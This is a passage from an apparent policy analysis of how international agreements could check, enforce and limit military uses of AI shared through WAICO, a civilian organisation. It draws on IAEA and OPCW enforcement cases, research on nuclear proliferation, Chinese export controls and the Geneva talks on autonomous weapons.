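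A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's models that year. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, since unmonitored groups of chips might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that the statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more compute. That correction is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem for a treaty, since armed forces could use the smaller models too.

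States could limit the compute used for research instead of lowering the threshold and inspecting more civilian work. Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵, so halving research compute while keeping labour the same slows modelled progress by about 27 per cent (0.5⁰·⁴⁵ = 0.73). Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules on research compute. Such rules would slow the development of new general-purpose models, including those that armies might adopt later, but would not restrict models that already exist.

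Another idea is to measure the model instead of the chips. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would still apply to a developer that used more efficient algorithms to train with less compute, because better algorithms also lower the loss.

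Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response and welcomed shared measures, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Military adaptation usually happens at a late stage too, so a hospital translator and an army translator built from the same model would have the same pretraining loss.

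### Rules that need less proof

More optimistic researchers reply that states do not have to verify everything. Baker argues that checking large-scale training through chips could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons, if states prepare well in advance. They would need, among other things, secure and affordable ways to inspect chips. His argument is persuasive for large training runs, but it does not extend to the server that adapts the translator.

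States could also agree on rules for known military sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines secure devices attached to AI chips. It suggests that governments may often trust their intelligence services to find a rival's important military facilities, and would then not need to inspect civilian compute. For instance, two rivals could declare their largest military data centres and accept meters that limit how much training takes place there.

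The same work acknowledges that some dangerous military uses may not depend on easy-to-find facilities, and that armies may convert civilian drones. It suggests that devices might detect when a chip is controlling a military drone and shut it down, but calls this speculative. A cap on declared sites would at least make the largest military projects slower or more expensive. It would also give an army a reason to move work into civilian data centres, so the cap's value would depend on how quickly the other side detected the move.

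A promise that humans will make every decision to launch nuclear weapons is narrower still. It concerns nine states and a few command systems, and it would not restrict AI used for payroll, translation or drones. Most governments would also fear that their own software could start a nuclear war. Rivals might therefore accept modest evidence, such as published orders, talks between officers or a demonstration of the steps a crew must take to launch.

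An inspector who watched two officers turn their keys could not confirm that a state keeps humans in control of nuclear launch, because a computer might be able to send the same signal another way. No state would open its launch network to let inspectors check. Some governments may also see a reason to cheat. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, although by most accounts people still had to take the final step. Even so, a rule on nuclear launch needs less proof, mainly because states gain less by breaking it.

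Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of technology when the technology is in the dead zone. A state can observe an attack on a satellite or a hospital more easily than the software behind it. But the evidence arrives after the damage. Some rules would remain hard to check even then, because the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person approved its target.

An organisation that lends AI could check for military use more easily if it kept the model on its own computers. Doctors could send text to the hospital translator, but the army could not copy its weights or train them further. The organisation's staff could check a sample of requests and would probably notice intercepted radio messages among the medical notes. The hospital would have to let outsiders see some of its patients' records, or remove the names first. This arrangement would not work for the open-source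 models that WAICO plans to support.

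## Who would rule on a breach, and what could they do about it?

Even if the staff of an AI organisation found intercepted radio messages among a hospital's translation requests, the discovery would not stop the army. Somebody with authority would have to rule that a state had broken a duty. Other governments would then have to agree on a response and impose a penalty severe enough to change what the state did. Enforcement of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties has most often stalled when governments had to agree on a response.

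### What the IAEA's board can do

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the board finds a breach, it must demand a remedy and inform the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not fully correct the breach "within a reasonable time", the Agency can withdraw its help and equipment and suspend the state's membership rights.

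*IAEA safeguards sanctions*, by Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, observes that the agency's formal penalties are practically limited to withholding nuclear help. These penalties hurt a state only as much as it depends on that help. In 2007 the board cut 22 of the IAEA's technical projects in Iran, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counts six cases of non-compliance that the IAEA had dealt with by 2022. North Korea and Iran resisted, while Romania and Libya were easy cases because their governments had already decided to cooperate. Romania's new leaders reported breaches by the regime they had overthrown, and Libya had just given up its weapons programme.

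### North Korea: 44 months from referral to test

North Korea first announced it was leaving the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the decision in June. For the next year it let inspectors do little more than maintain their seals and cameras. The director general told the board in December 1993 that such limited checks no longer gave "any meaningful assurance" of peaceful use, according to an IAEA fact sheet. In 1994 North Korea left the IAEA, so the board could no longer threaten the country's membership rights. A deal with the United States that October froze North Korea's plutonium production.

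The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called this "a dangerous precedent" (IAEA, 2002). The board condemned North Korea on 6 January 2003. On 10 January the government announced again that it was leaving the NPT, and on 12 February the board referred the case to the Security Council (Acronym Institute, *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation*, 2003).

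The finding was easy, and the board took only six weeks to act on it. But the Security Council imposed no penalty for the expulsion. China, North Korea's neighbour and ally, preferred talks, which it hosted in Beijing. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, almost 44 months after the referral. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test, and added more after another test in 2009, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). Earlier sanctions might have prevented North Korea from getting the weapon.

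### Iran: from sanctions to air strikes

The first attempt to enforce Iran's promises went better. An exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA investigated for more than three years before its board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council then adopted six resolutions on the programme (US Congressional Research Service, 2019). Several imposed sanctions, and Russia and China voted for them. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief.

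Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits. A state that expects penalties whether or not it complies has much less reason to comply.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), names three places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The Agency had linked these places to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that inspectors therefore could not rule out diversion to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.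 It did not need proof of a weapon, because Iran's safeguards agreement obliges Iran to answer inspectors' questions.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, complaining that the Agency had not condemned the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

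### Sanctions that no veto could stop

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal foresaw that Russia or China might one day protect Iran, so they made sanctions return by default. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. That would take a resolution, which needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and can be vetoed. CFJC Today's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline* describes the procedure as veto-proof by design.

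Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. On 26 September, a proposal by Russia and China for six more months of relief failed by four votes to nine, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In the view of the three European countries, the six old resolutions came back into force that weekend. Russia's representative replied that there had been no snapback "and there will be no snapback".

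The design worked on paper, but UN sanctions depend on each government to carry them out, and two of the most important, Russia and China, deny that these sanctions exist. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a new term for the experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted in favour, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States accused them of suppressing reports about their own dealings. China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

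The IAEA's board kept postponing its report to the Security Council. The Statute makes the report mandatory but sets no deadline, and governments wanted to give Iran time to change course, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains. When the board did put pressure on Iran by passing a critical resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

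The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped almost all its safeguards work in Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, almost 15 months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says Security Council action is unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral and hold vetoes.

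As of November 2026, inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. In the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran has verified the fate of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At 60 per cent it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced in June 2025.

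Iran denies any breach. It argues that the attacks caused the loss of access and that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear facilities. The danger to the sites is real, but the board's June 2025 finding came before the bombing and concerned questions that had been open for six years.

### Syria: a small penalty, years late

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia helped arrange a deal to avoid that. Under the deal, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The Security Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke the agreement.

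Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. Joint UN-OPCW investigators blamed them for several attacks, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. That November, Russia also vetoed extending the investigators' mandate.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons, but Syria did not. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office.

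The suspension of Syria's voting rights did not persuade President Bashar al-Assad's government to correct its declaration. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new authorities invited the inspectors in and recovered the country's voting rights in July 2026. The suspension may have given them a modest reason to cooperate, since they wanted to restore Syria's standing abroad.

| Case | Finding | Response by governments | Penalty | Effect |
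|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2002–06 | Within days | Board referred the case; Security Council did not penalise | None before the test | Nuclear test |
| Iran, 2002–15 | After about three years | Permanent members agreed | UN sanctions | Deal limiting the programme |
| Iran, 2025–26 | June 2025 | Referral 15 months later; permanent members split | Old sanctions, which Russia and China reject | No access to bombed sites |
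| Syria, 2013–24 | From 2016 | Vetoes in the Security Council; OPCW members acted alone | Loss of vote and office | None until the government fell |

The first Iranian case is the only one of the four in which a formal penalty helped change a government's policy, and all five permanent members of the Security Council supported those sanctions. Four cases are too few to prove that their agreement was decisive, and Iran also faced heavy American and European sanctions by 2015. Still, a body that relies on the Security Council for penalties can expect little help from it when those five members disagree.

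### When the suspect has a veto, or pays the bills

A permanent member of the Security Council suspected of a breach can veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. The veto protects the United States, Britain and France as much as China and Russia. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days, which forces an explanation but cannot overturn the veto.

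Other governments can still act outside the Security Council. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. In November 2023, Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, in a vote that no country could veto. Neither step made Russia admit to a chemical weapons programme, but losing the seat reduced its influence over inspections.

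An organisation's main funder can put pressure on the people who run it. In 2002 the United States, the largest contributor to the OPCW, wanted to remove the organisation's director-general, José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold money. Bustani said they wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The next year an international tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back.

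Host countries also have leverage because they issue visas. When the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, the UN General Assembly had to move its debate from New York to Geneva to hear him.

China is WAICO's founder, its host and probably its main funder. A Secretariat in Shanghai would depend on China for its offices, its visas and much of its budget, which would make it hard to accuse the Chinese army of a breach. An American-led body based in Washington would have the same problem with the Pentagon.

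### A complaint to WAICO

Suppose one WAICO member supplies the hospital translation model to another through the organisation's matching platform. A year later, the supplier learns that the recipient's army has adapted the model to read intercepted messages, and complains.

The supplier would first need somebody to establish the facts. The Secretariat could write to the accused government, but Magliveras describes no inspectors and no duty to answer. Iran's refusal to explain itself was a breach, but a WAICO member could apparently ignore the letter without breaking any rule. The supplier would then have to rely on the army's engineers having published a paper, as ChatBIT's developers did.

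The complaint would then go to WAICO's Council. The accused government could object that armies fall outside the organisation's civilian remit. The supplier's best reply would be that the remit binds WAICO itself, so the Council must ensure that its own platform is not serving an army. This argument could justify stopping further help but would not make the army's conduct a breach. Without consensus, a decision would need two-thirds of the votes cast. Magliveras mentions no rule that would stop the accused state from voting.

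If the Council agreed with the supplier, it could close the platform to the recipient or end a joint project. It could also insist that future contracts ban military use. Expulsion looks doubtful, since Magliveras reports no clause that allows it. Under the general law of treaties, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend a treaty towards a state that has seriously violated it, but here the state has probably not violated the treaty.

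The army would keep its translation model in the meantime. The IAEA can at least ask for fuel rods back and count them when they arrive, but nobody could confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model.

If China's army were accused, the Chinese government might easily find the 12 allies it needs to block a decision in a full Council, because many members joined to get Chinese technology and training.

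WAICO could borrow the reversed vote from the Iran deal. Under its contracts, access to shared models and services could lapse 30 days after a complaint unless the Council votes to continue it. With 38 members voting, an accused state would need 26 votes to keep its access, instead of 13 to block a penalty. But a rival could cut off an innocent member by complaining, so the Council would need a quick way to dismiss weak complaints. This reform also looks unlikely soon. In September 2026, three of WAICO's signatories, China, Russia and Iran, jointly argued that the IAEA's referral of Iran had no legal basis.

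### Can states be deterred without formal penalties?

A weak enforcement clause might not matter if states feared exposure, the loss of foreign technology or the reaction of their rivals. Each of these fears has worked at least once, though under conditions that may not hold for military AI.

The best evidence that exposure can change a government's behaviour comes from Iran. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure it faced after its secret nuclear work was revealed in 2002. The American invasion of neighbouring Iraq that spring may also have frightened Iran's leaders. In Syria, repeated public findings did not stop the attacks. Publicity seems to deter a government when it expects worse consequences to follow. No such consequence is known to have followed the ChatBIT revelations.

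Cutting off access works best against a state with few other suppliers. Iran could do without the IAEA projects it lost in 2007, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with competitors. A small WAICO member that relied on Chinese models and computing would have more to lose, especially if the supplier ran the models on its own machines and could switch them off. Losing WAICO's help would have little effect on China.

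Reactions by rival states have had the largest effects. The American threat of force in 2013 persuaded Syria to surrender most of its chemical arsenal, which no vote at the OPCW could have achieved. Military strikes wrecked Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium they had been checking. Few governments would go to war over a military use of AI such as translation software. A rival that suspects a secret military AI programme is more likely to speed up its own than to attack, and if both sides expect this, the risk of being suspected will not deter either of them.

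## Can civilian cooperation strengthen military programmes?

A civilian organisation can strengthen its members' armed forces without breaking its own rules, because an army can use many of the same skills and tools as a hospital or a university. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in nuclear energy, where they still disagree about its size. WAICO's help would probably add little to China's military AI, but it could matter more to a member whose army has hardly anyone who can adapt an AI model.

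### Did peaceful nuclear help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued that civilian nuclear cooperation strengthened military programmes. He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, under which one state gave another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. States that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann found a higher risk even from help that suppliers considered innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor.

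The article grew out of his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, which used Cox regression. This method compares the states that start a weapons programme at each point in time with those that have not yet started one, and estimates how much each factor changes the chance of starting.

Fuhrmann argues that civilian help builds knowledge and a nuclear bureaucracy that wants to use it. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and completed a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. North Korea drew on that experience in the 1980s to build the facility that produced plutonium for its 2006 test. South African officials said their weapons programme came out of a "technological can-do mentality", which Fuhrmann traces partly to cooperation with the United States. India's 1974 nuclear explosion also drew on civilian cooperation, using plutonium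 from a Canadian reactor.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) provides a closer parallel to WAICO because it studies help from an international organisation. It examines the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. The paper found that states receiving the programme's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The finding does not extend to the programme's support for cancer treatment and farming.

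### How the pattern could arise without any effect

Both findings are correlations, and the way states choose partners could produce them even if nuclear help made no difference. States that face a dangerous neighbour seek nuclear help more often, and their allies are keen to give it. These threatened states are also more likely to want a bomb, with or without help.

| | States | Weapons programmes among states with help | Weapons programmes among states without help |
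|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 20 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Not threatened | 80 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| All | 100 | 5 of 36 (14%) | 4 of 64 (6%) |

Within each group, help has no effect on the chance of a weapons programme. But in the bottom row, states with help look more than twice as likely to start one, because a larger share of them were under threat.

Fuhrmann's dissertation contains evidence that real suppliers behaved somewhat like this. They favoured their allies and states with which they shared an enemy. States were more likely to receive nuclear technology if they were already pursuing nuclear weapons, and less likely if they had legally renounced them. Weapons programmes therefore had some influence on which states received help.

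A researcher can account for threats by comparing states that face similar ones, as in the rows of the table, but secret intentions are much harder to account for. A government that privately wants a bomb may ask for training in reprocessing years before anyone can date the start of its weapons programme, so the training will appear to have come first. Brown and Kaplow's result is particularly open to this objection, because such a government would have good reason to ask the IAEA for help with the fuel cycle.

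Counting agreements is also a crude way to measure help, since a signed agreement may deliver a reactor, a few student exchanges or nothing.

Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann in the journal International Security (*Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had studied a narrower category he called "sensitive" assistance, which covers help designing a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. By his count, 12 countries had received such assistance since 1950, and they were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig's result is easier to explain than Fuhrmann's, because producing the material is the hardest part of making a bomb. Fuhrmann's broader claim about training matters more for WAICO, but the evidence for it is weaker.

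### Scrutiny and dependence

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepts that nuclear power gives a state skills useful for a weapons programme, but argues that it also creates political obstacles to one.

Scrutiny is one obstacle to using civilian nuclear cooperation for a weapons programme. A state with nuclear power stations buys equipment abroad, has reactors that satellites can see and usually accepts inspectors. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted planned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Iraq attracted less attention by working on enrichment in secret. In 1983 the CIA judged that an Iraqi bomb would depend on a foreign reactor, and it underestimated the enrichment work that followed.

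The other obstacle is dependence on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government caught building a bomb could lose the fuel it needs for electricity.

Miller lists 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Only five had started building a power reactor beforehand, and only Argentina had one running. Another 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued a bomb. He finds that states with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to acquire them once they tried.

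A finding of "not significantly" is weak evidence with so few cases. Of the ten countries on his list that had an energy programme at some point during their pursuit, five got the bomb, compared with two of the seven that had none. If energy programmes made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 35 per cent of the time. The figures don't show that energy programmes helped, but a small benefit would probably have produced similar figures.

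Another difference is that Miller counts power stations, while Fuhrmann counts many kinds of agreements, including those for research reactors and training. Both could be right if power stations attract scrutiny that training abroad does not.

Training may also help military programmes less than it appears to. Hymans (2011) argued that civil nuclear cooperation often "subtly but seriously" hampers the growth of developing countries' capacity to build nuclear weapons. For example, a physicist with a foreign degree can leave for a better job abroad, and the weapons programme at home then loses expertise it needs.

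### What changes when the technology is AI

The nuclear studies examine whether civilian cooperation led states to start weapons programmes. Many armies already use AI, so it makes more sense to ask whether cooperation helps an army build a system sooner or build a better one.

Miller's two obstacles, scrutiny and dependence, are also mostly missing. Scrutiny restrained nuclear programmes because most states had promised not to build a bomb, so evidence that a state was building one brought pressure from other governments. A WAICO member breaks no promise if its army hires engineers from a WAICO course. Dependence is possible only if the member relies on models that somebody else runs.

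However, nothing WAICO is likely to share is equivalent to the sensitive nuclear assistance that Kroenig studied. A state needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb, so a supplier of either can make a decisive difference. An army that wants AI can download a published model or hire a contractor without WAICO's help.

### What could WAICO give an army?

WAICO plans to offer a matching platform, training, joint research and open-source projects. 孙 and 周 also describe "AI+" projects, which apply AI to ordinary industries in ways that suit each country. A military AI programme needs people, models, computing power and data, and WAICO could help much more with some of these than with others.

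| What the army lacks | How WAICO could help | Likely military value |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Training and joint research | Lasting, if they stay in the country |
| Models | Open-source projects | Small, unless the model fills a gap |
| Computing power | Matching members with suppliers | Enough for adaptation, far too little for a leading model |
| Data | Joint research | Usually small |

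Civilian cooperation probably helps military programmes most by training skilled people. A course that teaches engineers to adapt a language model to medical records also teaches them most of what they need to adapt it to intercepted messages. If a small country has 40 engineers who can do this and WAICO trains 40 more, the army has twice as many people to recruit from. The IAEA has normally required no safeguards on fellowships, and WAICO would find it even harder than the IAEA to follow what its students do afterwards.

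Models would add less, since anyone can already download capable ones, as the Chinese researchers who adapted Llama did. The exception is a model that nobody has had a commercial reason to build. Suppose WAICO's members jointly develop a good speech model to help nurses talk to patients in a language that few companies serve. If people across the border also speak that language, the neighbouring army gains a listening tool that it could not have bought.

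A small amount of computing power could be enough to adapt an existing model for military use. Adapting the model with 70 billion weights in the earlier example took 700 chip-hours, so a university that received 10,000 chip-hours for medical research could do it 14 times. The same allowance is far too small to train a leading model from scratch.

Civilian cooperation helps military programmes less with data than with anything else. A joint project on crop disease might share thousands of satellite images, but an army needs images with the tanks and radar stations labelled. Armed forces collect those images themselves or get them from allies.

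An army that got everything in the table would still need drones, sensors, secure communications and time to test them together. A targeting model is of little use to an army that cannot see or reach the target. WAICO's civilian limit rules out help with weapons, so what it provides would fall well short of a working military system.

### Which members would gain most?

China would gain little military capability from WAICO's courses and shared models, because it would supply much of their content. But foreign engineers who learn on Chinese models may go on using them, and joint research could give Chinese laboratories access to data and talented people from abroad. These gains would be mainly commercial and diplomatic, although some of the laboratories also work for the Chinese army.

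Members with some engineers and a capable army but little AI of their own have the most to gain. A very poor state may lack the staff, electricity and equipment to build a military system from what a training course teaches. Magliveras expects WAICO to concentrate on Asia and Africa, and countries there differ greatly in their capacity to do this.

Russia and Iran are hard to place on this scale. Both have large armed forces and experienced engineers, but Western export controls and sanctions restrict their access to advanced chips. Computing power would therefore help them more than training. If a Russian university used the matching platform to find a Chinese data centre with spare chips, a civilian project could relieve a shortage that also affects the Russian army. No such deal is known, and Russia and China could arrange one without WAICO.

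Civilian technology can also strengthen an army indirectly by making the country richer. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model this with two countries, a technology leader and a laggard, that each divide their resources between weapons and production ("guns versus butter"). They find that the leader has an incentive to block a technology transfer when the technological gap is large, the countries' output is poorly protected and the laggard can absorb only a limited amount of new technology.

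A later version by Camacho and colleagues applies the same problem to developed and developing countries, which both have a reason to arm because international institutions are weak. By this logic, China should be more careful about helping Vietnam, with which it disputes territory in the South China Sea, than about helping Togo. Vietnam and Togo have both signed WAICO's agreement. The result is theoretical, and trade or friendship may matter more to governments than they do in the model.

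### The case for sharing anyway

WAICO's supporters base their case on development. According to 孙 and 周, the aim is for developing countries to benefit equally from the new wave of AI. Without help, many of these countries would have to buy AI on terms set by a few foreign companies, or go without it. For example, a clinic with no interpreter needs a translation model even if the army could also use one.

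They can also argue that it is unfair to deny poor countries a general-purpose tool because their armies might use it. Armies also use roads, electricity and computers, but few people would withhold these from a whole country for that reason. The governments best placed to withhold AI, including those of the United States and China, use it in their own armed forces. The NPT recognised a similar claim when it confirmed its members' right to civilian nuclear energy, although members without nuclear weapons also promised never to acquire them.

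The argument is convincing for basic training in AI and for models that are already public. Withholding these would hurt clinics and schools, while a determined army could get most of what it needed from other sources. The argument is less convincing for large amounts of computing power or for a model that tracks vehicles from the air, because these are harder to replace and closer to what an army wants.

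A supplier could reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own computers, but it could then cut the clinics off during a political dispute. Miller credits this kind of dependence with restraining nuclear programmes, but many developing countries hope to escape it by building up their own AI.

### Could China's export controls act as a check?

WAICO's agreement apparently sets no conditions on how members use what they receive, but a supplier's own laws may. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and lists preventing misuse among its aims. Until a final list takes effect, exporters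 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Licensing could become an *end-use check*, a check on who will use an export and for what. Officials could ask foreign buyers to promise civilian use, and could refuse licences to buyers with ties to an army. The effect would depend on how the technology spreads. The table is based on the assumption that the hospital's translation model is on the list, which is unlikely for such an ordinary tool.

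| How the model reaches the hospital | Treatment under the draft | Chance of stopping military use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has already published it | Exempt | None, since the army can download it |
| The developer exports it as open source | Simplified licensing | Little once the model is public |
| The developer installs a private copy abroad | Covered | Some, before the export |
| The hospital uses it through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered | Depends on whether the supplier monitors requests |

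The exemption for public technology also covers published research papers, so the controls would probably not restrict most basic training. WAICO's open-source projects would face at most the simplified procedure. The rules would therefore affect private transfers of advanced systems most, which is sensible because these are the hardest for an army to replace.

Export officials have caught dual-use purchases partly because equipment can be counted. In 1998 Iraq ordered several lithotripters, hospital machines that break up kidney stones, along with 120 extra electronic switches as "spare parts". The same switches can detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Fuhrmann's dissertation, Germany authorised the machines but the spare switches never arrived. A hospital would request only one copy of a translation model, so the quantity would not alert officials to a possible military use.

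The Chinese government would also run this check for its own purposes. It could refuse a licence to protect a commercial advantage, or approve one for a friendly army, and the other members of WAICO would have no say. The controls apply only to exports, so they would not limit what the Chinese army does with the same technology at home.

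## What else could limit military AI, and could a civilian body help?

States discuss military AI mainly in four places: the UN General Assembly, expert talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, a series of summits known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), and a group of states that support a declaration launched by the United States. By December 2026, none had produced a binding rule on AI. Armed forces must still obey the general laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians even if software suggested the target.

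### Large majorities in New York

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects do not bind states, but the votes show governments' positions. According to Bruun and colleagues, in December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and another on military AI in general by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed both. China abstained on the first and did not oppose or abstain on the second.

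Both resolutions were modest. One called for more work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations", and the other arranged three days of informal talks for June 2026. Support for action on autonomous weapons appears to have held up since then. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports almost as many supporters in what seems to be the 2026 vote.

The United States changed course in its 2025 votes, having backed the autonomous weapons resolution the year before. Bruun and colleagues attribute this partly to the new administration.

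The states that signed WAICO's agreement disagree about autonomous weapons. Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, Russia and Belarus voted against it, and China and Iran abstained. If WAICO had a military remit, its Council would face the same disagreement.

Many governments have yet to work out a position on military AI other than autonomous weapons. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on the subject, only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 that replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier.

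### How "negotiate" became "elaborate" in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision.

By 2025 support was growing for two-tier rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest. Most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan argued that the laws of war already require such control, while the United States called it useful guidance. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to start negotiating.

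The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide the next step. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) gives a detailed daily account of how the wording changed, though he writes for an organisation that favours a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had bracketed all its operative parts as disputed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

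Supporters of a treaty made one concession after another on Friday night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still provided for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text provided for them to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions.

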